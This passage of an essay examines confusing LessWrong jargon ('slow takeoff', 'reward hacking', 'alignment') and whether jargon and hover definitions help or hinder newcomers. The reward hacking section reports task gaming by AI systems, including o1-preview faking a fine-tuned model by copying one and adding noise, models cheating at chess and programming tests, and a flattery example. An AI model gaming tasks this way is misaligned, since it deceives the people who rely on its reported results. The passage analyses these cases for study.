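The word "slow" also made a startling forecast sound moderate. A commenter on Arnold's post remembered people dismissing Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff as science fiction and recommending Christiano's slow one as the sensible view. But Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to the industrial revolution at up to 100 times the speed. If the industrial revolution lasted 150 years, a takeoff at 100 times that speed would last a year and a half.

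LessWrong's wiki page *AI Takeoff* treats "slow" and "soft" as synonyms. It defines a soft takeoff as one in which an AI improves itself over years or decades, and a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months. Christiano draws a different distinction, as the four hypothetical futures below show.

| What happens | Christiano's definition | LessWrong's page |
|---|---|---|
| World output doubles in four years, and later in one. AI takes three years to go from human level to superintelligence. | Slow | Soft |
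| World output doubles in four years. AI then goes from human level to superintelligence in a month, and output doubles within a year. | Slow | Hard |
| AI takes three years to go from human level to superintelligence but stays in the laboratory. Output grows normally until the AI's release, then doubles within a year. | Fast | Soft |
| Output grows normally until AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a month, then doubles within a year. | Fast | Hard |

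The page doesn't mention Christiano's sense, although its last edit, on 30 December 2024, came three months after Arnold's post. LessWrong's later copy has the same definition, and the site's related page, *Intelligence explosion*, also separates hard from soft takeoffs by speed alone. Arnold's post has the "AI Takeoff" tag, but in about March 2025 it was fortieth in the tag's list of posts, so few people who came for a definition would have seen it.

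Arnold wanted people to say "smooth" and "sharp," or else "soft" and "hard," which have a longer history. But LessWrong's own page defines "soft" takeoff in years and decades, so a writer who switched from "slow" to "soft" and linked to that page would invite the misreading Arnold wanted to prevent. People also often use "soft takeoff" and "slow takeoff" interchangeably, according to CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, whose AI safety textbook still uses "slow takeoff."

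Arnold ran a poll in the comments on replacement terms, but several people rejected every pair. One said that a yes-or-no label carries too little information, and preferred to name a starting point and an end point and estimate the time between them. Another suggested writing three numbers, such as "1.5/1/0.5 years," which is precise but awkward to say aloud.

Arnold thought the term "slow takeoff" had wasted a lot of time in arguments on LessWrong, and the comments partly support this. Arnold also predicted that the term would mislead policymakers, and offered to bet on it. One commenter was willing to take the other side, depending on the conditions of the bet, and was sure at least that no president would say "slow takeoff" in a speech about AI. Nobody in the discussion gave an example of a policymaker whom the term had misled.

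### "Reward hacking"

In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it for what it does. The reward usually stands in for something harder to measure, and a system may learn to collect the reward without doing what the developers wanted. In one well-known case, a system meant to race a boat learned to score more by spinning in circles and picking up power-ups.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave this a formal definition. Let P be the proxy, meaning the reward that the developers actually use, and let R be the true reward, which measures what they really want. A policy π is a way of behaving, and J is the total reward that a policy can expect. The proxy is unhackable if, for any two policies,

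J_P(π′) > J_P(π) implies J_R(π′) ≥ J_R(π).

Under this condition, a change in behavior that raises the expected proxy reward (J_P) never lowers the expected true reward (J_R). The boat game fails this test because spinning has a higher J_P than racing but a lower J_R.

More recently, people have used "reward hacking" for any kind of cheating by a language model. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model without changing what the script did. After several failures, o1-preview had the script copy an existing model and add random noise to make the copy look fine-tuned. METR counts behavior like this as reward hacking, although nobody was training o1-preview at the time and it received no reward for its score.

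Azarbal (2026), in *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, gave the two senses separate names. The older sense is "misspecified-reward exploitation," and diagnosing it requires knowing what reward the system was trained on and what the developers wanted instead. "Task gaming" means cheating on a task described to the model, and an observer can recognize it without knowing anything about the training.

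Exploiting a bad reward and gaming a task often occur together, but either can occur alone. A chatbot that learns to flatter people because its reward favored flattery is exploiting a bad reward, but it isn't cheating on any task. Researchers have also produced task gaming without a bad reward, by training a model on documents about reward hacking and even by training with perfectly accurate rewards.

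The distinction affects how to stop the cheating. If a model cheats because its training rewarded cheating, developers should fix the rewards. But if the cause is something else, such as a habit of persistence that a good reward encouraged, Azarbal suggests that it may help more to make the model comfortable with admitting defeat. People who use one name for both may assume the first cause without checking. Azarbal cites a paper that introduces the subject with cases of bad training rewards and then shows that language models cheat at chess, but doesn't study how those models were trained.

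The broad sense has some merit, though. One researcher imagined building a test environment for a friend, in which a model gets a high score by doing something unwanted. It would be odd if the builder had to know whether the friend had used the score for training before calling this gaming. That's a good reason to have a word for the behavior itself, but "task gaming" or "cheating" would work.

"Reward" has also caused a different confusion. In 2022 Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce systems whose main aim is to get reward. When language models began cheating on programming tests, readers asked whether this had proved him wrong. In *2025-era “reward hacking” does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he answered that it hadn't, because the models were looking for unintended solutions to their tasks rather than pursuing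 the reward signal. He pointed to an experiment in which Claude could rewrite its own reward function but did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner himself had drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions were wrong before he remembered what the original essay was about. He thinks the question would hardly have come up if everyone had said "specification gaming" instead. The example is striking because Turner wrote the essay and is unusually careful about words.

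The Alignment Forum's *Reward hacking* page consists of one sentence and a link to a related page. It gives the older sense of the term, which covers only systems trained with reinforcement learning. It also treats "specification gaming" as a synonym, but the meanings don't quite match. *Specification gaming* (Google DeepMind, 2020) defined that term as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and gave the example of a student who copies homework answers. That definition would also cover o1-preview's trick.

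Azarbal recommended keeping "reward hacking" for the older sense, as the wiki does. One commenter agreed and said they might adopt Azarbal's terms. But later in the year, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) used the term for any undesirable strategy that scores highly without being the intended behavior. The measures it mentions include user ratings, benchmark scores and unit tests, which developers use variously for training, testing or both.

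### "Alignment"

In *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment (and we need the latter to survive)* (2026), the LessWrong user plex argued that "alignment" has come to mean a much easier problem than it used to. It first referred to building minds that would still produce good results if they became far more capable than humans. AI companies and many safety researchers now use it for getting current systems to do roughly what people ask.

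According to plex, an AI isn't aligned in the original sense if someone can use it to write code that breaks other AI systems' safeguards and sets those systems to work on dangerous research. A product could pass all its maker's tests and still fail this one. plex worries that when companies announce progress on "alignment," people take this to mean that the harder problem is getting easier.

The change has a lot to do with incentives. Companies already employ machine learning experts, who can run an experiment on a current model and see whether it worked. The results make products more useful, and funders can easily judge them. Theoretical work on superintelligence has none of these advantages. The word's meaning can shift towards the work that attracts the most people and money without anyone being dishonest.

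LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe a similar mechanism from outside the community. To the public, "alignment" suggests harmony between AI and human values, but researchers often measure it by narrow stand-ins, such as how well a model matches people's recorded preferences. Companies can benefit from the broad meaning and fall back on the narrow one when challenged. Like plex, LaCroix and colleagues don't assume that anyone intends to deceive. They disagree with plex about what the word should suggest, but both think it leads people to give modest technical results too much credit.

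plex's history of the word is a little too neat. plex credits it, tentatively, to the computer scientist Stuart Russell in about 2014. According to LessWrong's *AI alignment*, Russell coined "value alignment problem," and for only one part of the subject, matching an AI's preferences to human ones. The page came from Arbital, and LessWrong's revision history shows that an early version spoke of "value alignment theory." A later one replaced this with "AI alignment" or the "alignment problem for advanced agents."

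The definition kept its scope when the name changed. The early version was about making a "highly advanced" AI produce good outcomes in the real world, and the present one is about "sufficiently advanced machine intelligences." LessWrong's copy lists its last update as 17 February 2025, during the import from Arbital, and doesn't mention the newer sense. According to the page, "advanced agent" and "good" are placeholders for ideas still under debate, so people can disagree about what even the original definition covers.

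Other pages define alignment more loosely. A short description on Arbital, in Yudkowsky (2015), *AI alignment*, calls it the problem of creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea." A good customer service bot could fit that description. EA Forum's *AI alignment* defines alignment as research on how to align AI systems with human or moral goals, and doesn't mention how powerful the systems are. A newcomer who read only that page would see nothing odd in a company claiming to have aligned its chatbot.

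Newcomers had noticed the problem before plex wrote about it. In January 2025, the user who had asked for a big dictionary of the community's jargon posted another question, which LessWrong lists as "are there 2 types of alignment?"

Using two names wouldn't settle the disagreements in the comments on plex's post, because they are about what a safe AI has to do. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic wants Claude to refuse or redirect some requests, so its work isn't just about products that do as they're told, whether or not that work would be enough for a superintelligence. Another objected to plex's test, arguing that it isn't obvious an aligned model should refuse to write an attack on AI safeguards for a researcher who wants to study it and defend against it. A third thought that society could prevent dangerous AI research by surveillance, as it does with nuclear weapons, instead of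 relying on each model's own safeguards.

Someone else proposed "local" and "asymptotic" alignment. A system is locally aligned if its good behavior holds within a known range of conditions. It is asymptotically aligned if people have reason to become more confident in it as it does more work. plex agreed that the new terms were more exact and added a note to the post, but thought they were less likely to catch on. One reader found the original title easier to understand and wanted both pairs of terms.

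### Advice on naming

Members have suggested several ways to keep a term's meaning consistent. One is to link each term to its intended definition the first time it appears in a post. The member who suggested this also wanted to punish writers who then used the term differently, though someone else preferred to reward those who kept to the definition.

All three wiki pages give only one of the two rival senses, so the change in usage neither started on those pages nor is reflected in them. Someone who used "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense and linked it to *AI Takeoff* would send readers to the wrong definition. Lenses could add to the confusion if they defined the word differently. Writers would do better to link to the post that introduced the sense they mean, or to define the term in a few words. The editors could also list both senses, as the old wiki did for "Bayesian."

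Readers can miss even a clear note about how a term is used. METR had explained in a footnote that it was following the common practice of calling all cheating "reward hacking," and that the models received no reward for their scores on its tests. A commenter quoted the footnote under Azarbal's post, and Azarbal's thanks suggest that Azarbal hadn't known about it, despite having just surveyed how people use the term. Azarbal then disagreed with the rest of the footnote, in which METR took the cheating as evidence that models had learned to cheat for reward in training, since the cheating could have had other causes.

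Another piece of advice is to choose odd names that nobody can mistake for ordinary words. In "The Pink Sparkly Ball Thing" (2016), Malcolm Ocean argued for "unique, non-obvious terms for nuanced concepts." Such a name would have helped with "slow," which every reader thinks they understand. It might also have helped with "alignment." Before "alignment" became the usual term, many people in the community spoke of "Friendly AI." One commenter on plex's post wished the community had kept "Friendly," but another replied that people would have confused it with the everyday word or deliberately watered it down. plex's summary supports the reply, since it describes the easier problem as "making Claude friendly."

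But people can misunderstand even an odd name, as when they wrongly guess the meaning of "demisexual" from its parts. Long names are also hard to keep in use. Arnold would have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous" takeoff but expected people to drop them because of the extra syllables. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" has ten syllables, so it will probably have the same problem. Christiano called one narrower sense of alignment "intent alignment," but plex thinks few people are still that careful.

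The title of a 2012 post by lsparrish, "Avoid inflationary use of terms," is good advice for individuals but less promising for a whole community, because the people who stretch a term often gain by it. A company that says its model "usually follows instructions" sounds less impressive than a competitor that calls its model "aligned." One commenter on plex's post had tried to resist the watering down of "alignment" and found it "pretty hopeless given the incentives."

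Writers could also coin fewer names, as the 2017 post "Against naming things, and so on" proposed. This works rather well for takeoff, since "AI will take about two years to get from human level to superintelligence" is longer than "slow takeoff" but hard to misread. It works less well in conversation or in a headline, where a whole sentence is too long. Looking for the perfect name can also delay a post. Arnold had first tried to write the complaint about "slow takeoff" three years earlier, but got stuck on whether to recommend "smooth" or "soft" and published nothing.

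Perhaps the most practical suggestion from the 2017 discussion was to ask what else people might want to use a new term for and to name that as well, so that they have less reason to borrow the new term. Azarbal did this by offering "task gaming" to people who want to talk about cheating, though years after "reward hacking" had spread. The approach is more likely to work while a term is still new.

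### Measuring a community's words

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who were already annoyed by a word. Researchers have also measured how specific words are to particular communities on Reddit, a large collection of forums. For a word w and a community c, the score is

score(w, c) = log [P(w | c) / P(w)] ÷ −log P(w, c).

P(w | c) is the word's share of all the words the community writes, and P(w) is its share across all the communities combined. If the two are equal, the score is zero. P(w, c) is the chance that a word picked at random from the whole collection is w and comes from c. Dividing by −log P(w, c) keeps the score between −1 and 1.

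This would find coined terms, but it could miss ordinary words with a special local sense. The researchers therefore calculated a second score for senses. They used software to group each word's occurrences by the surrounding text, then applied the same formula to each group as if it were a separate word. The invented numbers below are for a community that writes 1 percent of all the text.

| | Uses per million words in the community | Uses per million words overall | Score |
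|---|---|---|---|
| "Update," in any sense | 200 | 50 | 0.11 |
| "Update," meaning to change one's beliefs | 160 | 3 | 0.30 |
| A coined word that nobody else uses | 200 | 2 | 0.35 |

"Update" looks fairly ordinary until the senses are separated, and then it scores almost as high as the coined word.

To check the scores, the researchers used glossaries that Reddit users had written for their own communities. They compared 2,184 glossary words with 431,773 others on the first score, and 807 with 194,700 on the second. Glossary words tended to score higher on both. The method could therefore suggest which words a LessWrong glossary should cover, including words that regulars no longer recognize as jargon.

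A high score means that a word is distinctive, but its meaning may still have changed over time. Detecting such a change would require sorting the word's uses by year and checking whether one sense was replacing another. That might work for "alignment," because posts about chatbots and posts about superintelligence contain different words. It would be harder for "slow takeoff," because people who mean different things by it write very similar sentences.

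Na and DeDeo (2022) applied a related measure to LessWrong in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, a study of argument styles. They found six groups of words and phrases that people tend to use together when they argue on Reddit's Change My View forum. One group, which included "defined as" and "distinction between," was typical of arguments about definitions and clarity. It made up 15.0 percent of the argument patterns in LessWrong comments and 12.8 percent of those on Change My View. The group also includes requests for clarification, so the figures probably overstate how often people argue about what a word means.

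LessWrong readers scored comments dominated by this pattern slightly lower, about 0.1 points below an average of 3.5, except in discussions of AI, where there was no difference. On Change My View, where people mark the comments that changed their minds, these comments were 18.5 percent less likely than average to do so. This may be because arguing about words rarely persuades anyone, or because two people who discover that they meant different things by "slow" stop arguing without either changing their mind.

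## Does the jargon keep newcomers out?

Newcomers still have to learn a term even if its meaning hasn't changed. People who complain that LessWrong's jargon keeps newcomers out may mean that newcomers can't understand the posts, don't feel welcome, or never write anything themselves. These problems don't always occur together, since some readers understand the jargon but don't want to join, and others join right away but misuse many of the terms. A glossary may therefore solve one problem without solving the others.

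### Getting stuck on a word

Replies to the October 2024 request for one big dictionary pointed to the Concepts page and *Rationality: A-Z*, and a team member mentioned JargonBot, which wasn't out yet. Someone else later found the glossary to *Rationality: A-Z* by accident and went back to post the link. LessWrong also had a short jargon list. A newcomer had to know about all these collections and guess which one contained a given word.

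The jargon list can also be hard for beginners. Its first entry, ADBOC, stands for "Agree Denotationally, But Object Connotatively," a phrase newcomers may well have to look up too. It means accepting what a statement literally says while disliking what it suggests.

Experienced readers also get stuck on jargon. One who had followed the community since before LessWrong existed didn't know the term "Hamming question" in a post. The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them, and CFAR teaches people to ask the same about their own lives. The post's writer answered that LessWrong's search box would have found the term, that the paragraph made sense without it, and that explaining community jargon every time would defeat its purpose. The reader replied that people who don't know a term also don't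 know whose term it is, so they can't tell where to search. The reader had the better argument, since a link would have explained the term to outsiders without making the sentence longer for regulars.

Some jargon seems to have no advantage over ordinary words. In another discussion, a member complained that the community coins words for things that already have names, and someone answered that people always say this without giving examples. A third person offered "funge against" and asked what it adds to "displace," "crowd out" or "substitute for," but had found only two uses of it on LessWrong. The words that cause newcomers the most trouble are probably much more common, and regulars have better reasons for using them.

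A writer on the EA Forum, whose users share much of LessWrong's vocabulary, was more worried about newcomers trying to use the jargon. People without a scientific or technical background pick up "updating" and "outside view" (judging a case by how similar cases turned out) to make themselves heard. They get the words slightly wrong, and experienced members decide that talking to them isn't worth the time. The writer had gone to school in France as an American child and remembered how people ignored someone whose French was halting.

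The post gives one person's impressions, and its writer called it a ramble. But it describes people who want to take part and have something to say, and who fail because regulars treat fluency in the jargon as a sign of competence. An aerospace engineer replied that quantitative thinking had been essential to the movement's success, which may be true, but a person can reason well about numbers without knowing the phrase "outside view."

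### The case for short names

Babcock, the developer who wanted people to use more jargon, was responding to Rob Wiblin, a member of the effective altruism movement who had recommended plainer words. Babcock agreed with Wiblin that speeches and writing edited for a particular audience shouldn't contain words the audience doesn't know. But people often write as they think, without editing, and few can switch easily between two vocabularies. If they try to stop using a term in public, they may also stop thinking with it.

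According to Babcock, a short name is useful mainly because it comes to mind more easily than a long phrase and people can combine it with other ideas, not because it saves time. For example, "steelmanning" means giving the best defense of a position, usually one you disagree with. Babcock thinks that people who lose the word will notice less often that they could do this, or that someone else is doing it.

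Babcock's other examples vary in strength. Wiblin's alternative to "updated" was "changed my mind," which suggests a reversal, but someone whose estimate has gone from 10 to 20 percent still thinks the thing is unlikely. Babcock also likes the word's vagueness, which lets people say they have updated upwards without committing to a new number. "I'm a bit more confident than I was" does the same in plain English, though it's longer. The choice hardly matters to newcomers, who can usually guess roughly what "updated" means.

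"Credence" is a philosophers' word for how confident a person is in a claim. Babcock objects to replacing it with Wiblin's phrase "estimate of the probability" because that suggests there is one correct probability, independent of any person. Two people with different information can reasonably have different credences. Babcock would rather be "occasionally inscrutable" than accidentally start an argument about the correct probability. The objection is fair, but "I'm 20 percent confident" also avoids that implication and needs no glossary.

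"Moloch" is the hardest term for outsiders. Moloch was an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children, and Scott Alexander used the name for situations in which everyone acts sensibly and the result is bad for all. For example, each fishing crew may take as much as it can because the others will, until the lake is empty. Babcock thinks that people who say "coordination problem" instead will stop noticing when harm that looks like a villain's work really comes from such a situation. That could be true of people who have read Alexander's essay, but a newcomer can't guess the meaning from the name and might even conclude that there is a villain.

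Babcock's examples show that some of the proposed replacements lose part of the meaning, but not that every plain wording would. Babcock gives no evidence that people who know a name notice more, though this seems plausible. A longer phrase also gives up the brevity that Babcock cares about. The weakest example is "agenty." Babcock says that "proactive and independent-minded" destroys the concept and that explaining it properly takes many more words, but doesn't supply them, so a newcomer who reads the defense still doesn't know what "agenty" means.

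One reply suggested an article that would give the nearest ordinary phrase for each piece of jargon and explain the difference, if any. This format would also suit glossary entries. An entry on "credence" could start with "estimate of the probability," which a newcomer already understands, and then explain how "credence" differs. A term like "funge against" would probably not need an entry.

### When a term is worth its cost

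In *Against jargon* (2017), the philosopher Amanda Askell calls a new term "jargon" only if its benefits don't outweigh its drawbacks in the setting where somebody uses it. By this test, "equitable relief" might be jargon when a politician says it to voters but not when one lawyer says it to another.

She lists six drawbacks. Three mainly concern outsiders, who have more to learn before they can join, may find the words alienating or just weird, and may seem incompetent to insiders for not knowing them. The other three affect insiders as well. A name can make a vague idea seem precise or a minor one seem important, and it can act like a patent. If somebody coins "glopping" for debating an issue while one participant is upset, anybody who later gives the old advice not to do this seems to be borrowing that person's idea.

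Askell accepts that a name for a central idea can make a community easier to join, because it shows newcomers that there is something to learn. She prefers names close to an ordinary description, such as "emotionally charged debating," since people who don't know the definition will still get roughly the right impression. Malcolm Ocean instead recommended odd names that nobody can mistake for everyday words. An odd name is less likely to change meaning, but newcomers have to look it up.

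Her test is hard to apply on LessWrong because regulars and first-time visitors read the same posts. Regulars know what "credence" means, but a visitor may have to stop and look it up. In the 2017 post that started the discussion about gaslighting and geology, Raymond Arnold suggested holding some words to a higher standard than others.

He took the idea from Magic: The Gathering, a card game whose designers regularly add new rules. A pack contains eleven common cards, three uncommon ones and one rare one. New players don't buy many packs, so most of their cards are common, and the designers pay particular attention to how complicated the common cards are. They also sum up some rules in a keyword. "Trample," for example, means that when other creatures block an attacker, any damage left over goes through to the opposing player. The word brings to mind an elephant pushing past something small,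 which makes the rule easier to remember. About 16 keywords are always in use, few enough that a beginner can realistically learn them all.

In Arnold's version, common jargon consists of terms that an author hopes the general public will use. They should be memorable and hard to misinterpret, and they should not sound like insider language. Expert jargon is for people who already accept a larger body of ideas, and its precision matters more than its accessibility. On this view, "update" is common jargon and "ultracontribution" is expert jargon.

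This is sensible advice for someone inventing a word, but it doesn't do much about existing words. LessWrong's jargon list is alphabetical, so beginners can't tell from it which 16 words to learn first. A card company can make sure that beginners get mostly simple cards, but nobody controls what newcomers to LessWrong read first, and they may arrive through a link to the most technical post of the month.

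### Should newcomers feel intimidated?

Some members don't want the vocabulary to be too easy. One person who replied to the October 2024 question, also very new to the site, wanted others to feel "a little intimidated by the jargon" before joining a discussion. This user argued that each word stands for a complicated idea that may depend on other ideas, so people should usually read about those first. They said popular physics is great for readers with some humility, but many others come away thinking they can debate with physicists. The user was glad to have spent their early days following links and learning before joining in.

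When a member of The Motte, a discussion forum that grew out of the readership of Scott Alexander's blog, posted a glossary for newcomers, a commenter objected to glossaries in general. The commenter argued that newcomers would pick up "the signifiers but not the signified" and could then pretend to know the community much better than they did, making it harder for regulars to tell who had done the reading.

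Others replied that the forum's own rules tell people to speak plainly. One doubted that the pretense would work, since somebody who talked about "priors" while calling for censorship of harmful ideas would still stand out. The glossary's author thought it silly to keep using words from blog posts almost ten years old without explaining them, and hoped that links to those posts would get newcomers to read them.

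The glossary's entry for "prior" suggests that the commenter had a point. It correctly begins with what a person believes before considering new evidence, but then adds that having a prior of X essentially means believing X. Someone who remembers only the second part will use "prior" as a fancier word for "belief" and sound like a regular without understanding the concept. That is a reason to improve the entry rather than remove it, because newcomers would otherwise copy the word from other people's comments, which probably teaches them even less.

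Both objections assume that easy explanations make people overconfident. In some earlier experiments, people who read an easy text about science did overestimate how well they understood the subject. But in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon and found no such effect from the plainer versions. Readers of these versions also thought better of the author's integrity and goodwill.

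Jargon can create false confidence too. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one, participants read about why some candy gives off light when people crush it. A circular version of the explanation was only that crushing the candy can result in visible light. When the researchers added that "charged leptons collide," people found the explanation more satisfying but no easier to understand. They seem to have assumed that the unfamiliar words supplied what was missing. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had a similar effect. Adding jargon to a complete explanation made it harder to understand and no more satisfying.

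The effect shrank when people had to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation. This suggests that asking newcomers to explain a term would encourage humility better than leaving it unexplained. A newcomer who tries to put "Moloch" into their own words will soon find out whether they understand it.

### Do pop-up definitions help?

The most discouraging evidence about hover definitions comes from an Ohio State University experiment described in two papers. The researchers had 650 American adults read three paragraphs, one each on self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. About half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest read plain versions. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) gives the example of a robot that works through "motion scaling and tremor reduction" in the jargon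 version and makes "more precise and less shaky" movements in the plain one. Half of those who read the jargon could hover over a term to see a definition, which used the plain version's wording.

*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) found that text about technologies felt harder to read when it contained jargon. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated its ease at 4.57 on average with jargon and 5.27 without, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Offering definitions had no detectable effect. People who found the reading harder also resisted the message more, saw more risk in the technologies and supported them less.

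In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, Shulman, Dixon and colleagues (2020) looked at how the same people saw themselves. Those who read the jargon identified less with the science community, which was associated with less interest in science and a lower opinion of their own understanding. They also felt less qualified to join discussions about science, according to Ohio State University. Shulman's explanation was that readers take difficult words as a sign "that they don't belong," and that a definition comes too late to change this.

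If that holds for LessWrong, pop-ups won't do much to make newcomers feel welcome. They may still help newcomers understand what they read, but the experiment didn't test that. It also compared people who could open the definitions with people who couldn't, so the first group could include readers who never moved the pointer over a word and saw no definitions. The one small benefit was that people who were offered definitions supported the technologies slightly more.

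Medical researchers have directly tested whether definitions help people understand jargon. NoteAid is a program that underlines the medical terms in a patient's record and shows an everyday explanation when the reader hovers over them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of NoteAid in a Community Hospital Setting* (Lalor, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 174 people, mostly patients, at a Massachusetts hospital. Participants read 14 passages from medical records and, for each one, chose which of three sentences was closest in meaning to the part in bold. The hover definitions raised the average score from 64.6 to 72.7 percent. The score rose by about as much among 200 people recruited online, who were younger and better educated.

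In an earlier trial, reported in *Improving Electronic Health Record Note Comprehension With NoteAid*, Lalor, Woolf and Yu (2019) gave one group hover definitions and another a link to MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's reference site, which they encouraged people to search. The hover definitions raised scores, but the group with the link did no better than people without any help. Sending a newcomer to LessWrong's Concepts page is a lot like sending a patient to MedlinePlus. Even if the explanations are excellent, the reader has to leave the text, find the right page and come back.

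Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues (2021) got a less encouraging result in *How to Put It Plainly?*, a German experiment in which about 1,100 people without a psychology degree read summaries of research on resilience. One version left the technical terms unexplained, another added a glossary, and a third used everyday language instead. The glossary made the summaries feel about as easy and understandable as the everyday language did, but it didn't help people answer a question about the main finding.

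| | Terms unexplained | Terms with definitions | Everyday words instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical passages, hospital group: correct answers | 64.6% | 72.7% | No such group |
| Medical passages, online group: correct answers | 75.6% | 83.0% | No such group |
| Research summaries: correct answers | 63.6% | 62.0% | 68.8% |
| Research summaries: "I can participate in a discussion about the topic" (1 to 8) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

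The last two rows are the best support for the commenter on The Motte. People with a glossary felt more ready to join a discussion but knew no more than people without one. However, the knowledge test had only one multiple-choice question for each summary.

The tests also measured different things. Lalor and colleagues asked what a phrase meant while the definitions were still on the screen. If a passage mentioned "ferritin," knowing that this has to do with iron in the blood was nearly enough to answer the question. Kerwer and colleagues asked about the point of a whole text after people had finished reading it. A definition can explain a word without explaining the sentence's role in the argument. Most LessWrong posts are arguments, so a newcomer could hover over every term in one and still miss the point.

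The German result also favors Wiblin's advice over a glossary. When an everyday phrase would do, using it helps newcomers more than defining the technical term. Definitions make more sense for words like "ultracontribution," which have no everyday equivalent.

It's harder to explain why definitions made the reading feel easier in Germany but not in Ohio. The German participants spent at least three minutes on each summary, but the Americans could move on after four seconds, so more Germans may have used the definitions. The Germans also saw a separate glossary and didn't have to hover over each word.

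Readers usually say they want definitions. In *A very first clue on the subject*, a focus group study of similar German summaries, both laypeople and professionals asked for more explanation, such as a glossary, pop-ups or a few words in brackets. Some of the terms that confused them were ordinary words used in a technical sense, such as "attention." LessWrong uses "update" in a similar way. *A Contextual Help Browser Extension to Assist Digital Illiterate Internet Users* (2026) describes a tool that adds pop-up definitions to web pages. Of the 25 people who tried it, 72 percent said it made them more likely to read other articles about technology, and none found the pop-ups distracting. But the trial was small, and people often say they will read more and then don't.

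### Readers who want to be there

The participants in these experiments read what the researchers gave them, while people on LessWrong choose to visit, which could matter a lot. *Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) surveyed 393 Americans in the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Each read about the virus, the risk of floods or federal emergency policy, with or without 20 technical terms. Jargon made the policy text feel 0.74 points harder on a seven-point scale and the flood text 0.47 points harder, but it had no significant effect on the Covid-19 text.

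The researchers' explanation was that people who badly want to know something will put up with difficult words. Readers may also have known the words already, since the news was full of them at the time, and the gap between the Covid-19 and flood results was just small enough to be chance. Still, the explanation fits LessWrong's regulars well. Someone who is seriously worried about AI will probably work through a post on deceptive alignment even if they have to check the wiki in every paragraph.

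But it doesn't fit every newcomer. The imaginary Grouchy Gary, who follows a link from Hacker News out of mild curiosity, is more like the people reading about floods. Many people have to understand something about a subject before they care about it, so they meet the jargon before they have a reason to work through it. Few of these readers are likely to appear in discussions on LessWrong, because people who give up after a paragraph have no reason to come back and complain. The user who wanted a dictionary was motivated enough to open an account and ask for one.

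The harm also depends on which words a writer uses. In a later experiment, 209 people read about a cancer drug, with or without terms for scientific methods, such as "random assignment" and "causality." The terms made no significant difference overall, perhaps because people learn many of them at school. On LessWrong, frequent use of "update" would probably put off fewer visitors than a mention of Moloch in the first sentence.

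### Words as badges

Jargon can also show who belongs to a group. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog thought K. Eric Drexler had added to his difficulties by coining "eutactic," "machine phase" and other words while arguing that nanotechnology was feasible. A new word makes discussion clearer if it spreads widely, but if only one group adopts it, it sets that group apart and gives people something else to fight about.

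Members disagree about whether the community's jargon has kept newcomers out. In one discussion, a user cared more about how fast the community's ideas advance than about how many people can follow them, and thought well-chosen jargon makes ideas easier to learn anyway. Another replied that new acronyms usually mean a field is turning inward, with its members competing for status instead of making progress. The first user thought LessWrong had chosen its words unusually well, but called "Bayesian" a failure because people had stretched its meaning too far.

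Newcomers have a reason to use jargon themselves. Shulman told the journalist Chris Woolston that researchers early in their careers tend to lean on technical language to show that they belong, and that she often sees this in graduate students. If new LessWrong members do the same, they will be among the heaviest users of words they recently found difficult. The EA Forum writer's account suggests they might do this because regulars judge them by their vocabulary, so they can't safely write in plain English until people know them.

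The essayist Sheon Han understood all the jargon but eventually tired of it, so a glossary would not have helped. Han discovered LessWrong in 2015, read the Sequences and followed several related blogs, but never joined the site or went to a meetup. In *Rat Traps* (2024), Han praises the best of this writing but complains that terms such as "updating," "inferential distance" and "ugh field" have become clichés through imitation. Han also thinks much of the writing is in a style that has "already internalized its audience," which makes it unlikely to persuade anyone else.

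### Reading without posting

Very little of this evidence concerns people who stay silent because of jargon. *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency, Self-Efficacy, and Information Seeking* (2025) comes closest, reporting that jargon made employees less confident in their abilities and less inclined to ask for information or share it. If newcomers to a forum react the same way, it seems doubtful that a little intimidation will send them to the background reading, as some hope, because jargon also discouraged looking things up. But the experiment measured what employees intended to do, and colleagues have different reasons to speak up than strangers on the internet.

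LessWrong doesn't seem to have published a survey asking readers why they don't post. The number of visitors almost doubled in 2025, so the jargon can't be putting everyone off, but that figure doesn't show how many stayed or commented. Newcomers may also keep quiet because of moderation. Moderators check their first post and comment, hold them to a higher standard if they write about AI, and limit how often they can write. Someone whose first post ends up on the public page of rejected posts may well not try again.

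A new user's silence doesn't always mean the jargon scared them away. The new user who spent the early days following links would have looked the same in any count of new accounts.

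## Does the vocabulary cut the community off from academic research?

Academics who visit LessWrong have to learn its vocabulary, even if they have studied the same ideas for years under other names. Critics think the different names separate the community from academic research, because members who learn an idea by its LessWrong name may never find the research on it, and academics may be put off reading further.

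### Where do members think the words come from?

In 2018, someone who ran an online dictionary of the community's jargon wondered whether it should also explain where the words came from. Readers could then match LessWrong's terms with academic ones and look up the research. To find out how much members already knew, the dictionary's owner ran the *LessWrong Diaspora Jargon Survey*. (The "diaspora" is the blogs and chatrooms where many members kept talking after the site declined.)

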